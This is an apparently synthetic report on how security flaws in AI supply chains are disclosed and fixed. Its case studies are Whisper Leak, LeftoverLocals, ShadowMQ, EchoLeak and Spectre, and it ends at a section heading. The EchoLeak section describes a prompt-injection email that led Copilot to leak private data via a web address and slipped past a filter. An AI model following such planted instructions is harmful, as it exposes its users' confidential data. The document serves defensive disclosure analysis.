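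Piao and colleagues also found that just 5% of vendors accept reports about content safety, such as discriminatory, toxic or misleading output. They counted supply-chain flaws separately and found that four of the 264 vendors, or about 1.5%, have policies that explicitly accept them. Even those four vendors do not necessarily promise to pass a report on to another company.

Model providers are easier to report to than most other AI vendors. Almost half (48%) mention AI in their policies, compared with 17% of other vendors. Only 8% have no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning. Piao and colleagues suggest that application makers may say less about AI because they do not control the models they use. They recommend that these companies either forward relevant reports to the model provider or publish which AI services they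 use and where to report flaws in them.

The second option would help the researcher in the writing-assistant example, who does not know whose model the product uses. It would take the office company little effort, although some companies may prefer not to reveal their suppliers. Forwarding also requires someone at the office company who can tell a flaw in the model from a flaw in the company's own code.

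A company's written policy can differ from its practice. The policy of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, does not mention AI flaws, but the company has fixed a prompt injection vulnerability that let an attacker run code. The study leaves out companies that only add a chatbot to their websites, so it covers few of the smaller integrators. Policies were also changing quickly. More than 15 companies updated their AI rules in the first eight months of 2025.

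The study gives good reason to doubt that writing to the nearest vendor is enough. It is weaker evidence for using a central body, because that body would have to find a contact at the same 96 companies. CERT/CC might get an answer where an unknown researcher does not, but Piao and colleagues did not test this.

### Whisper Leak: notice to every provider

Many people who find flaws in language models may not tell any company. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, published from 2019 to 2024, and found that researchers had not widely adopted coordinated disclosure. The study looked for evidence of disclosure in the papers themselves, so it would have missed researchers who told a vendor but didn't mention it in their paper.

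Geoff McDonald and Jonathan Bar Or of Microsoft, by contrast, tried to tell every provider affected by a flaw they called Whisper Leak. The flaw may let someone who can watch the encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot infer the topic of the conversation without decrypting it. McDonald and Bar Or tested 28 models in *Whisper Leak* (2025). They estimated that for 17 of them, an eavesdropper could identify a fifth of the conversations on a chosen topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic.

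The leak comes from the way providers send answers to users, so each provider had to change its own servers. This made it a horizontal case, in which many vendors need separate fixes. The company that trained a model could not protect people who used it through another host. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, leaked on both DeepSeek's and Microsoft's servers. If McDonald and Bar Or had told only the nearest vendor, they would have protected only that vendor's users.

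They began the research in January 2025, as Bar Or explained on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Whisper Leak* (2025). In June they sent providers a detailed technical description and offered demonstrations on request. Microsoft's security response centre helped manage the notices, and the two researchers also worked with the security teams of individual companies. They published in November, about five months after the first notices, with these results:

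| Provider | Response | When |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Added random text to its answers to disguise the traffic | August 2025 |
| xAI | Addressed the flaw | August 2025 |
| Mistral | Added a similar disguise | September 2025 |
| Microsoft | Rated the risk as moderate and added the disguise to models on its Azure cloud service | October 2025 |
| Several others, not named | Declined to make changes, for various reasons | By November 2025 |
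| Several others, not named | Did not respond, even after repeated follow-ups | By November 2025 |

The success rate is hard to calculate. McDonald and Bar Or say they notified 28 providers, but only 11 companies hosted the 28 models they tested. They may have written to other companies, or they may have counted models as providers. Four responses would be 14% of 28 providers or 36% of 11. They also thank Meta and "additional vendors" for helping to address the findings, so other companies may have done some work without completing a fix by November.

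These changes reduced the leak but did not stop it completely. On one Microsoft-hosted model, random text lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% means identifying every target conversation without error. McDonald and Bar Or thought this was probably enough to make the attack impractical with current methods, but they expected methods to improve.

Microsoft's public announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), gives a more favourable account. It names the four companies that had deployed protections and praises an "industry-wide response", but does not mention that others had declined or never answered. It also advises users to prefer providers that have protections. Users of other services could not tell whether their provider had refused, had ignored the notice or was still working on a fix. CERT/CC's public notes usually list each vendor's status, which would have helped these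 users.

Direct notice seems to have made a difference. Researchers had published a related leak in 2024, and the internet company Cloudflare added random text to its AI services that March. OpenAI and Microsoft took the same step only after McDonald and Bar Or contacted them. This suggests vendors do not always check their own products when they read about a flaw in someone else's. However, the newer attack also worked against some existing defences, so OpenAI and Microsoft may have acted because it worried them more.

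Neither McDonald and Bar Or nor Microsoft mentions notifying integrators, though some may have needed to know. If the office company relays a model provider's answers to its own users, its servers might discard the random text and recreate the leak.

Whisper Leak shows that a well-connected finder can persuade several large competitors to act within four months, but not how well an independent coordinator would have done. Microsoft was in an unusual position as the finders' employer, an affected provider and a competitor of the other providers. Its security team already had contacts throughout the industry, which a university researcher might lack. Some companies may also have been reluctant to take advice from a competitor, and CERT/CC might have had more success with them.

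### Trojan Source: direct contact followed by a coordinator

When Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson disclosed Trojan Source in 2021, they contacted vendors themselves and then brought in CERT/CC. The flaw lets an attacker write code that looks harmless to a human reviewer but does something else when it runs. They wrote in *Talking Trojan* (2022), a post on their research group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, that it affected almost all computer languages. The makers of many programming tools therefore had to decide whether to change their products.

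*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025) compares this case with 14 other large efforts to warn people about vulnerabilities. Boucher and Anderson first identified 13 vendors to contact. The coordinator, CERT/CC, added six more through its VINCE platform, bringing the total to 19.

Most of the bug-bounty programmes that Boucher and Anderson contacted handled the report successfully. Vendors that had outsourced their reporting to another company were slower to answer or harder to deal with afterwards. The researchers' main lesson about slow vendors was that a vendor's own security contact or bounty programme might work better for a long discussion. This advice is based on one case, and they could not test how the same vendors would have responded if contacted another way.

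Light Blue Touchpaper also warns that commercial bounty programmes and multi-vendor coordination have conflicting incentives, which could be dangerous. A bounty company works for the vendor that pays it and may have little reason to help that vendor's competitors. If its rules require a finder to keep a report confidential, the finder may have to choose between collecting the reward and warning other firms.

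The same two researchers had less success with a similar flaw in language tools, which Light Blue Touchpaper calls Bad Characters. Most of the model providers they contacted did not fix it at the time. Makers of programming tools may have had more experience handling security reports, or they may have considered Trojan Source more serious. Having the same finders makes the comparison useful, but too much else differed for it to show which route works better.

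Other cases that Chen and van der Ham-de Vos examined show that a coordinator can help a finder reach many more vendors. The researchers who found KRACK, a 2017 flaw in Wi-Fi security, initially identified at least six vendors. With CERT/CC's help, the number rose to 84. The finders of Ripple20 also needed outside help to reach hundreds of firms.

A coordinator cannot always make those firms cooperate. In a 2023 case involving software that helps secure internet routing, the Dutch national cybersecurity centre supported the researchers, but they still had to contact some vendors directly. Five vendors released fixes, two did not, and one stopped supporting its product. In the KRACK case, a vendor also refused to follow the agreed schedule. However, researchers who disclosed a flaw in the internet's naming system without a coordinator got late answers from a well-known vendor, even though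 they used its direct contact and bug tracker.

CERT/CC's clearest advantage is therefore in finding affected firms, while the evidence that it gets them to fix flaws faster is much weaker. A finder can write directly to the vendors it knows and ask a coordinator to look for the rest, as long as everyone has the same embargo date. For the model-serving library, the researcher could write to the volunteers and the office company on the first day while CERT/CC looked for altered copies like the model company's.

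### Reaching the people who run the software

Many people still need to hear about a flaw after the vendors have published a fix. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos call telling these people "notification" and distinguish it from "disclosure", which means warning vendors of a new flaw. In ten of the 15 efforts they studied, researchers tried to notify such people, usually by email. In one 2024 study, researchers notified the operators of 15,046 systems that exchange data with connected devices, and the operators fixed only 2.25% of the systems. The best result from a mass email campaign was 57%, for Heartbleed, a severe flaw in software that encrypts web traffic. But the researchers sent those emails three weeks after Heartbleed became famous, so many recipients had probably already heard of it.

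Comparisons within a single study are more informative than comparisons between different flaws. In a 2021 study of website owners, 76.3% fixed a privacy problem after receiving a letter, compared with 33.9% after an email. In two other studies, an internet provider could restrict a customer's connection and show a warning until the customer acted. In the first, 86.6% of restricted customers fixed the problem, compared with 75.1% of those who received only an email. In the second, 95% of restricted customers and 82% of those who received only an email began to remove malicious software, but these figures come from only 50 respondents.

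An internet provider knows its customers, and they have good reason to believe that its messages are genuine. A cloud host or model provider has a similar advantage when it writes to the companies that pay for its service. It could also show a warning in their control panel, which would be less drastic than restricting their access.

Two of the studies found that passing large numbers of notices to national response teams was ineffective, because the teams could not cover so many recipients. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos instead recommend the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for vulnerable systems and reports them to subscribers. They call this approach promising, but the one study that used it had no fix rate yet. An external scan also cannot detect a library that runs behind a company's firewall, or whether a writing assistant uses a particular model.

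These results suggest that finders have good reason to use CERT/CC to look for unknown vendors, while firms with customer accounts are probably better placed to warn their users. A single central body doing both would need far more contacts than any coordinator in these cases had.

### A test of central routing

Researchers could test whether central routing works better by randomly dividing new flaws that affect several vendors into two groups. In one group, the finder would write to every affected vendor it could identify, and in the other, CERT/CC or a similar body would manage the notices from the first day. Both groups would use the same report form and embargo. All vendors affected by a given flaw would have to be notified the same way, because vendors talk to each other and copy each other's fixes, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's.

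The results should include every affected firm, even those that neither route reached. Suppose a flaw affects 50 firms. If the finder tells ten of them directly and six make a fix, that is 60% of the firms told. If a coordinator tells 40 and 16 make a fix, that is only 40% of the firms told, but ten more firms have protected their customers. As a share of all 50 firms, 12% make a fix when the finder tells them directly and 32% when the report goes through a coordinator. To count all the affected firms, a separate team would need to keep looking for affected products after publication, without knowing which route the finder had used.

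The researchers should also record how long each firm took to reply and to protect its users, and whether anyone leaked the flaw. A coordinator that reaches twice as many firms but takes an extra month might do more harm than good if attackers are likely to find the flaw in that time.

Suppose every known affected firm has a mitigation before publication in 40% of cases with direct contact and 60% with central routing. A trial would need roughly 95 flaws in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. A university team is unlikely to find that many, but Anthropic might if at least one in twenty of its reported findings affected several vendors.

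Withholding a coordinator's help just to preserve the experiment would be wrong. The researchers should exclude flaws that attackers are already using, and finders in the first group could ask CERT/CC for help if a vendor did not reply within 15 days. The trial would then compare early coordination with coordination only when needed, which is the choice finders face in practice. Most of Anthropic's findings are in ordinary software, however, so jailbreaks and other flaws in models would need a separate trial, and researchers would first have to decide what counts as a fix for them.

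## Who can fix a flaw at each layer

Once the right firms know about a flaw, they may still disagree about which of them should act. One view is that the firm where the flaw began is responsible, because only that firm can remove it for everyone. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act leans towards this view by requiring manufacturers to report a faulty component to its maker. Another view is that whoever can reduce the danger soonest should act, wherever the flaw began. CISA's advice to put unpatched industrial controllers behind firewalls fits this view, as does OpenAI's plan to give early notice to organisations that protect others.

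The disagreement matters a great deal when the flaw is in a chip, in code that several projects have copied, or in a model built into other companies' products, but it does not matter when one company both writes and runs the faulty code.

### LeftoverLocals: a leak in graphics chips

A graphics processor (GPU) contains many compute units, each with a small, fast local memory where programs copy data they will soon need again. In 2023, Tyler Sorensen of the security company Trail of Bits discovered that some GPUs did not clear this memory between programs. A program could therefore read data the previous one left there, even if the two belonged to different users. The flaw, CVE-2023-4969, is known as LeftoverLocals.

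Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* measures the leak on a large desktop card, the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT. The card has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, so about 5.5 megabytes can leak each time a program runs. The language model in the test had about 33 layers, which the GPU processes one after another, so about 181 megabytes can leak per query at 5.5 megabytes per layer.

That was enough to reconstruct another user's chatbot answers with only a few wrong, missing or repeated words. The researchers identified the model from fragments of its weights and used a public copy to fill in the rest, so their version of the attack works best against models that anyone can download.

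To exploit the leak, an attacker must already be able to run a program on the same machine. Trail of Bits thought cloud companies were unlikely to share one GPU between customers without strict separation, and it found that phones mostly stop background apps from using the GPU. It could not confirm that cloud services or phones were safe, because the vendors document so little. It saw the leak on multi-user Linux servers and on desktop computers. AMD rates the severity as medium, which seems reasonable given the access an attacker needs.

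Trail of Bits sent its report to CERT/CC on 8 September 2023. On 11 September CERT/CC began contacting vendors and set a preliminary publication date of 11 December, which gave them about twice the usual 45 days. AMD acknowledged the report on 14 September and Qualcomm on 15 September. A week later the report reached Khronos, the industry group that maintains OpenCL and Vulkan, two standards for programming GPUs. NVIDIA replied on 29 September that its products did not have the flaw. Google, Microsoft and other software companies joined later.

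On 22 November, after vendors asked for more time, Trail of Bits moved publication to 16 January 2024. Much of the useful information came in the week before publication. Qualcomm released a patch on 11 January, and Apple confirmed some fixes on 13 January. On 14 January, Google told the researchers that it had seen the leak on some GPUs from a fourth vendor, Imagination.

The researchers tested 11 devices from seven vendors. The table shows what they found and how each vendor had responded by the day of publication.

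| Vendor | Test result | Response by 16 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Leak | Still investigating mitigations |
| Apple | Leak | Fixes in the A17 and M3 chips; an older iPad seemed fixed, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Leak | Firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | No leak on the device tested, but Google found one on others | Fix in its December 2023 driver kit |
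| NVIDIA | No leak | Confirmed that its devices did not have the flaw |
| Arm | Some leftover data, which Arm concluded was not a leak | Confirmed that its devices did not have the flaw |
| Intel | No leak on the device tested | No reply |

Trail of Bits contradicts itself by dating Apple's reply to 13 January and also writing that Apple never engaged with the disclosure. Apple probably stayed silent for four months and then confirmed its fixes three days before publication. The Imagination result shows that finding no flaw on one or two devices doesn't prove that a vendor's other devices are unaffected.

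### Why the researchers wanted the fix in drivers

A driver is the software through which the operating system controls a chip. Trail of Bits wanted vendors to fix the leak in the driver, by having the GPU clear its local memory after each program runs. That one change would protect every program on the machine, including those whose developers had never heard of the flaw.

Mesa, an open-source driver for AMD cards, already cleared the memory, but as a separate job, so a malicious program could get into the queue between the victim's program and the clearing job. To prevent this, the GPU has to run the program and the clearing as one step that nothing can interrupt.

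Until vendors made this change, the only general alternative was for programmers to overwrite local memory with zeros at the end of every GPU routine they wrote. Trail of Bits described how to do this but expected many users to find it difficult:

- The routines are often deep inside mathematical libraries, so an application's programmer may not know which of them use local memory.
- A compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, may delete the clearing step because nothing later reads the zeros.
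- Few tools exist for inspecting a finished GPU program, so it is hard to check that the step survived.

This approach also fails if any repair is wrong. Suppose a chatbot uses 20 such routines and programmers have a 95% chance of repairing each one correctly. The chance that all 20 are safe is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The office company from the earlier examples could not start this work itself. It would have to ask the volunteers who maintain its serving library, and they would have to ask the makers of the underlying mathematical library.

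A cloud host had the simpler option of no longer putting different customers on the same GPU. Trail of Bits calls this a blunt measure because it wastes expensive hardware, but the host could do it on the first day and knew it would work.

In its public note, CERT/CC expected a solution to need hardware makers, library makers, programmers, integrators and standards bodies. That is realistic, but the note does not suggest who should act first. Standards bodies can do little for chips already on sale but could prevent future leaks. The Vulkan standard already forbids drivers from breaking an operating system's guarantees about keeping programs' memory separate. Trail of Bits argues that several vendors violated this rule, and it knew of no general test that would have caught the violations. Khronos, which maintains Vulkan, said it was considering changes to its standards and tests.

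### What chip makers have fixed since

AMD's later work is the best documented. AMD promised mitigations from March 2024, according to SC Media's *AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, Imagination GPUs could leak AI secrets via ‘LeftoverLocals’*. The first arrived that May. AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears memory between them. AMD leaves this mode off by default because it slows the GPU, so an administrator has to turn it on.

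AMD's choice is defensible because a single-user computer gains little from the slower mode, while a shared server may need it. But many administrators will install the new driver and assume they are safe.

The fixes also took a long time to reach some products. AMD released a driver for one of its main data-centre chips, the MI300X, in May 2024. It released the Windows driver for the RX 7900 XT, the card in the researchers' demonstration, on 5 June 2025, almost 21 months after it acknowledged the report. When AMD last revised its bulletin, in July 2025, it planned to release Windows drivers for several older series of cards that October.

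Other companies had to wait for AMD before they could help their own customers. Red Hat opened its record of the flaw, *CVE-2023-4969 hw* (2023), in December 2023, and in May 2024 its staff were still referring people to an AMD driver planned for July. Cybersecurity Help listed Lenovo's update for its AMD graphics driver in a bulletin of 21 May 2025, *Lenovo update for AMD Graphics driver* (2025).

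Google told Trail of Bits that new versions of ChromeOS, its laptop operating system, would include mitigations for AMD and Qualcomm chips on the day of publication, about four months before AMD began its rollout. An operating-system maker that controls its own updates can therefore protect some users well before the chip maker protects the rest.

Clearing local memory was also only a partial fix. Sorensen and others later found that AMD's Linux drivers also failed to clear global memory, the GPU's much larger main memory. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, first published in February 2025, gives this leak a separate CVE identifier and a separate list of updates.

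Qualcomm's January 2024 patch covered only the Adreno 630 family of GPUs, according to SC Media. Older devices, such as those with the Snapdragon 835 chip, might still have had the flaw, and Qualcomm said more patches were in progress. Apple gave no details about older devices beyond the chips it named. These seem to be the last clear public statements from either company, so an owner of an M2 MacBook Air cannot easily tell whether Apple ever fixed the flaw on that model.

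Even a finished chip patch has to go through the device maker to reach a phone. Qualcomm's *January 2024 Security Bulletin* (2024) lists other flaws, including two that outside researchers had reported in December 2022. Qualcomm told device makers about them in July 2023 and the public in January 2024, more than a year after the reports. Qualcomm advises phone owners to ask the device maker whether their phone has the patch.

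### ShadowMQ: one unsafe pattern in many projects

Serving software is easier to change than a chip, but once other projects have copied its code, no single owner can fix every copy. This happened with ShadowMQ, an unsafe way of handling messages in Python's pickle format that Oligo Security found in Meta's Llama Stack and several other serving programs.

The CVE records confirm most of Oligo's account, but "fixed" did not always mean that the flawed code was repaired. Oligo Security lists vLLM as fixed because a newer, safe engine replaced the vulnerable one as the default. According to vLLM's advisory (2025), the maintainers decided not to fix the old engine because the repair would have been invasive and they believed few people used the vulnerable arrangement, in which one model runs across several machines. They told anyone using it to keep those machines on a secure network.

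Both descriptions are accurate. Somebody who installs vLLM today gets the safe engine, but a company that kept the old engine for compatibility had to protect itself. OSV's *CVE-2025-30165* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists affected versions only up to 0.8.5.post1, while vLLM gives 0.10.0 as the patched version. A scanner that used OSV's list would miss any vulnerable version released in between.

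NVIDIA's record, reproduced in the GCVE database (2025), covers all versions of TensorRT-LLM before 0.18.2. It describes an attacker with local access to the server, whereas Oligo describes an open network connection, which sounds much more urgent. The Hacker News also gives two severity scores for Meta's flaw, 6.3 and 9.3. Under Anthropic's new deadlines, a vendor would have 45 days with the lower score and 30 with the higher.

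Oligo dates Modular's patch to June 2025, but NVD's *CVE-2025-60455 Detail* (2025) did not appear until 18 November, days after Oligo published its findings. For five months, the patch existed but companies that relied on CVE identifiers had no entry to match against their software.

| Software | What the maintainers did | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, October 2024 | Installations from before the change, according to GCVE |
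| vLLM | Made a newer engine the default | The old engine, which they chose not to repair |
| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | Added a cryptographic check on messages, May 2025 | Versions before 0.18.2 |
| Modular Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack, June 2025 | Versions before 25.6 with one experimental feature turned on |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes by November 2025 | More cases of the same pattern in 2026 |
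| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | No fix by November 2025 | The original flaw, without a CVE identifier |

NVIDIA also published another flaw of the same general class in TensorRT-LLM in May 2026, as CVE Program's *CVE-2025-33255* (2026) records.

SGLang has had the most trouble. In March 2026 a researcher at Orca Security disclosed two more places where it unpacked pickle data from the network without checking the sender. CERT/CC coordinated the case, but Orca's *SGLang LLM Framework RCE Vulnerabilities* reports that the maintainers had not responded by publication. They later fixed both flaws in version 0.5.10, according to CERT/CC.

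CERT/CC told SGLang's maintainers about another group of flaws on 2 April 2026. It had no reply from them and no patch to offer when it published the flaws 46 days later in *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026). The same happened in July with *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). Another CERT/CC note describes a flaw that lets an attacker run code when SGLang loads model weights from a public repository.

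CERT/CC credits SGLang's maintainers with starting to replace pickle throughout the project, which should work better than fixing one instance at a time. In July, however, the unsafe format was still the default.

Meanwhile, the people who run SGLang could protect themselves. CERT/CC told them to keep its connections off untrusted networks and, in the July case, to change one setting to turn off the unsafe format. Many operators evidently need the advice about networks. Oligo found thousands of unencrypted connections of the relevant type open to the public internet. Some clearly belonged to working AI servers, though the count includes other software that uses the same messaging system.

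If only SGLang's maintainers were responsible, its users would have been unprotected until the maintainers fixed the flaw. Operators can act sooner, but only if they know they run SGLang. The office company in the earlier example might not know, so its cloud host would have to close the connection.

### EchoLeak: what an integrator could fix alone

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a company's emails and files to answer employees' questions. Microsoft built it largely on models from OpenAI, which makes Microsoft an integrator here. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security reported that an attacker could make Copilot leak private data by sending an employee an email, even if the employee didn't open it or click on anything. Aim called the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

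The attack relied on prompt injection. When the employee later asked Copilot about a business matter, Copilot could retrieve the attacker's email along with genuine documents. The model might then follow the email's instructions and put private data in a web address that led to the attacker's server.

Microsoft fixed this flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and nobody is known to have exploited it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent*. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft published an advisory in June that rated the flaw as critical and told customers they didn't need to do anything. The fix reached every customer without any action by device makers or administrators, although Microsoft took about four months to produce it.

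Customers had to rely on Microsoft's statement for this. GCVE's copy of the CVE record lists the affected product as "Microsoft 365 Copilot", with a dash in place of a version number. An administrator can compare an installed copy of TensorRT-LLM with version 0.18.2, but has no version number to check for a hosted assistant.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, explains that such attacks recur because they are possible whenever a system can read private data, reads text from strangers, and can send data out. An application maker can remove any of these conditions without changing the model. For example, it could stop the assistant's answers from contacting outside addresses, or keep strangers' emails out of any answer that draws on confidential files. In TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*, Aim's researchers object to that mixture in particular, arguing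 that an email from an unprivileged sender should not be able to relate to privileged data.

Each restriction makes an assistant less useful. An office assistant that ignores every email from outside the company, for example, cannot help much with customers or suppliers. An integrator therefore has a reason to keep all three conditions and rely on a filter to catch malicious text. Microsoft already had such a filter, and the researchers got past it by wording their email as if it were addressed to a person.

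After Microsoft's repair in May 2025, the model still tended to follow instructions in text that it should only read or summarise. The repair also did not protect the dozen other products in which Willison had already seen the same kind of attack. Anyone who finds a flaw like EchoLeak should therefore tell both the integrator, which can stop the theft, and the model provider, which may be able to make the next attack harder in every product that uses the model.

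### Filters, retraining and withdrawal

A model provider that receives such a report can filter the model's input and output, retrain the model or withdraw it.

A filter is the fastest of these fixes to deploy because it is separate software that leaves the model unchanged. A provider can put one in front of a hosted model in hours and protect every integrator that uses the service. But a filter has to recognise dangerous text in any wording or language. If each malicious email has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 100 different ones has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of at least one success. An attacker who finds an email that works can also reuse it until somebody updates the filter.

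A stricter filter blocks more legitimate work. If it wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000, a service that receives a million harmless requests a day will block 1,000 of them and annoy the users who sent them. The integrator may then ask the provider to relax the filter.

The provider can change the model itself by retraining it. It collects examples of the bad behaviour, trains the model to respond differently and tests the new version. A programmer who repairs the serving library can usually point to the faulty line and explain why the attack no longer works. Retraining, however, adjusts a very large number of weights, so the provider can only measure how often the model still fails. If a new version passes 300 tests without a failure, the provider can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, but only for prompts like those it tested, and an attacker will look for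 prompts that it did not test.

Retraining can also make a model worse at something else. For example, a model trained not to give instructions for making poison may get worse at answering harmless chemistry questions. Integrators may therefore stay on the old version for months if the provider lets them. The automatic retesting that Cattell and colleagues propose would at least show whether further training had brought back an old flaw.

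Withdrawal is the most complete remedy for a hosted model. Once the provider turns a version off, nobody can attack it through that service. But every product that depends on it stops working or has to switch to another version, which may have the same flaw. Withdrawal therefore works best when a recent update introduced the problem and the provider can return to the previous version. Withdrawal would be a poor response to prompt injection, which affects models in general.

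These remedies do not fix flaws elsewhere in the product. Retraining would not have closed SGLang's network connections, and to reduce the eavesdropping that the Whisper Leak flaw allowed, providers had to change how their servers send answers.

### Why nobody can recall downloaded weights

When a provider publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy the files and run them without contacting the provider. The provider can delete the files from its own page and ask hosting sites to remove other copies, but it has no technical way to disable copies on people's computers. It can publish a better version, though each user has to hear about it, download it and choose to switch.

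Models that users have altered are also harder to fix. If a start-up has trained a downloaded model on legal documents, installing the provider's new weights would erase that training, so the start-up would have to repeat it on the new version and test the result. Others may have built on the start-up's version, much as several operating systems inherited the uIP network code. A filter that the provider runs on its own servers does not protect downloaded copies.

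This resembles the problem of old software, except that some users want the flaw to remain. A company whose assistant leaks files through prompt injection is the victim, so it has good reason to install a safer model or restrict the one it has. Advisories and deadlines will not help with someone who uses a downloaded model to get poison instructions, because that person will keep the old copy and may be able to undo a new version's safety training by training it further.

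A provider therefore has to do most of its work to prevent dangerous outputs before it publishes the weights. Afterwards, it can warn the people who run the model for legitimate purposes and tell them what to restrict.

### The origin of a flaw and the speed of a remedy

The number of people who must act matters as much as how soon they can act. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a leaking chip, and the chip maker needs 500 days to produce a fix, which everyone installs at once. Without mitigation, they are exposed for a total of 500,000 organisation-days. If cloud hosts that serve 600 of them stop sharing GPUs on day 10, the total falls to 206,000. If all 1,000 have to protect themselves and only 200 do so on day 10, the total is 402,000. In both cases, the remaining organisations have to wait for the chip maker's fix.

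The best firm to respond first is therefore one that can protect many users at once and check that the protection works. Google could do this for Chromebooks and Microsoft for Copilot. Programmers who had to clear GPU memory by hand could neither protect many users at once nor check that the protection worked, even though some of them could have started the same day.

Mitigation by other firms can reduce the pressure on the firm where the flaw originated. AMD had less reason to hurry if cloud hosts had already stopped sharing its GPUs. This risk is a good reason to give the originating firm its own deadline and publish its progress separately from everyone else's. It does little to justify leaving users exposed in the meantime, because a coordinator can ask one firm for a mitigation this week and another for a repair next year, provided it contacts both at the start.

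| Layer | Who can act | Remedy | How it reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and drivers | Chip maker; operating-system maker | New driver or firmware; changes to later chips | Through device makers and system updates; an administrator may have to turn it on |
| Computing libraries | Library's maintainers | Safer routines, such as ones that clear memory | A new release that serving software and applications must adopt |
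| Serving software | Maintainers; owners of altered copies | Safer message format; checks on senders | A new release, with a separate repair for each altered copy |
| Hosted model | Model provider | Filter, retrained version or withdrawal | Through the provider's servers; integrators may need to test the change |
| Downloaded weights | Model provider; whoever runs a copy | New version; restrictions around the old one | Each user must download the new version, and altered models need retraining |
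| Hosting | Cloud company | Separate customers' GPUs; block dangerous traffic; update managed software | Centrally, except for software that customers manage themselves |
| Application | Integrator | Remove permissions; limit what the model reads and where it can send data | At once for an online product; through an update for an installed one |
| Use | Customer's administrators | Close network connections; change settings; turn the feature off | Directly, once the administrators know about the flaw |

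## How long a flaw can stay secret

Some firms can protect their customers within hours and others need more than a year, so people disagree about how long an embargo should last. Supporters of long embargoes want publication to wait for the slower firms, while supporters of short ones think attackers are too likely to find the flaw in the meantime. Red Hat's defence of a slower process is closer to the case for long embargoes, and Anthropic's new deadlines are closer to the case for short ones.

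### The Spectre and Meltdown embargo

Modern processors save time by guessing what a program will do next and starting on it early. This leaves traces in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory, and an attacker can use them to work out another program's data. In 2017 researchers found several ways to do this, which they named Spectre and Meltdown. Art Manion, who led vulnerability analysis at CERT/CC, told a US Senate committee that the data could include passwords and encryption keys, and that users of shared cloud servers were at particular risk (*Written Testimony of Art Manion*, 2018). Most of the flaws could be fully fixed only with new chips, but changes to operating systems and to microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor, could reduce the danger.

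Google's Project Zero reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and Arm on 1 June 2017. Its standard 90 days would have ended on 30 August, but it moved the date to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January, as Digital Trends reported. When the secret came out early, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked seven companies to explain the embargo. Their letters and later accounts give this sequence:

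| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Project Zero told Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Mid-July | Google's own incident response team found out |
| 25 October | Some Linux kernel developers heard rumours |
| November | The first public hints appeared |
| 3 December | A team in Graz, Austria, finished its own attack and wrote to Intel |
| Late December | FreeBSD, another open-source operating system, received notice |
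| 3 January 2018 | Attack code appeared, and Google published the flaws |
| 9 January | Planned publication date |

Intel (2018) told the House committee that a core group developed mitigations first. Intel then gave computer makers and cloud companies only what they needed to install the mitigations, on condition that they kept it confidential until 9 January.

Some firms learned late by accident. Project Zero told the chip makers that it had not informed anyone else, including the rest of Google, and that they were now responsible for doing so. The chip makers apparently missed this and assumed that Google knew. TechTarget's *Meltdown and Spectre disclosure suffered "extraordinary miscommunication"* (2018) quotes Matt Linton of Google's response team, who found out 45 days late. Linux developers waited almost five months. According to eWeek (2018), Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel developer,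 said in a talk that they heard even rumours only because a large operating-system company had pressed Intel to talk to them. Packet Storm's *Lawmakers Not Happy Chip Flaws Were Kept From Industry* reports that FreeBSD was also notified late and that the cloud company DigitalOcean complained about the embargo.

None of the seven companies told CERT/CC or US-CERT, the government's response team, about Meltdown and Spectre before publication, according to SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers*. Tom's Hardware's *Intel, AMD, Google Respond To US Government Meltdown/Spectre Inquiry* reports that Google regarded itself as a neutral finder and left decisions about notifying them to the vendors. AMD pointed out that reporting to CERT/CC was voluntary. Intel had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January.

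Senators were especially unhappy that Huawei, a Chinese company, had known before the US government did. At the Senate hearing, which MeriTalk (2018) covered, the committee's chairman said only IBM had reported contacting the government in advance. Arm's representative said Arm had done so too, after telling the companies that use its designs.

Intel defended its choice by arguing that an attacker had to run code on the target machine, which most industrial controllers do not allow. It also argued that telling the controllers' operators early would not have produced mitigations any faster and would have made a leak more likely. This is a reasonable argument about writing patches, but operators also have to test them, and a few weeks' notice would have helped them do that. Manion listed Intel microcode that made computers unstable, Windows updates that stopped some AMD machines from starting,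 and a Windows 7 update that let any user take complete control of the computer. Manion blamed these problems on the complexity of the technology and, in some cases, the lack of time to prepare, and advised industrial operators not to install the updates without significant testing.

### How the secret came out

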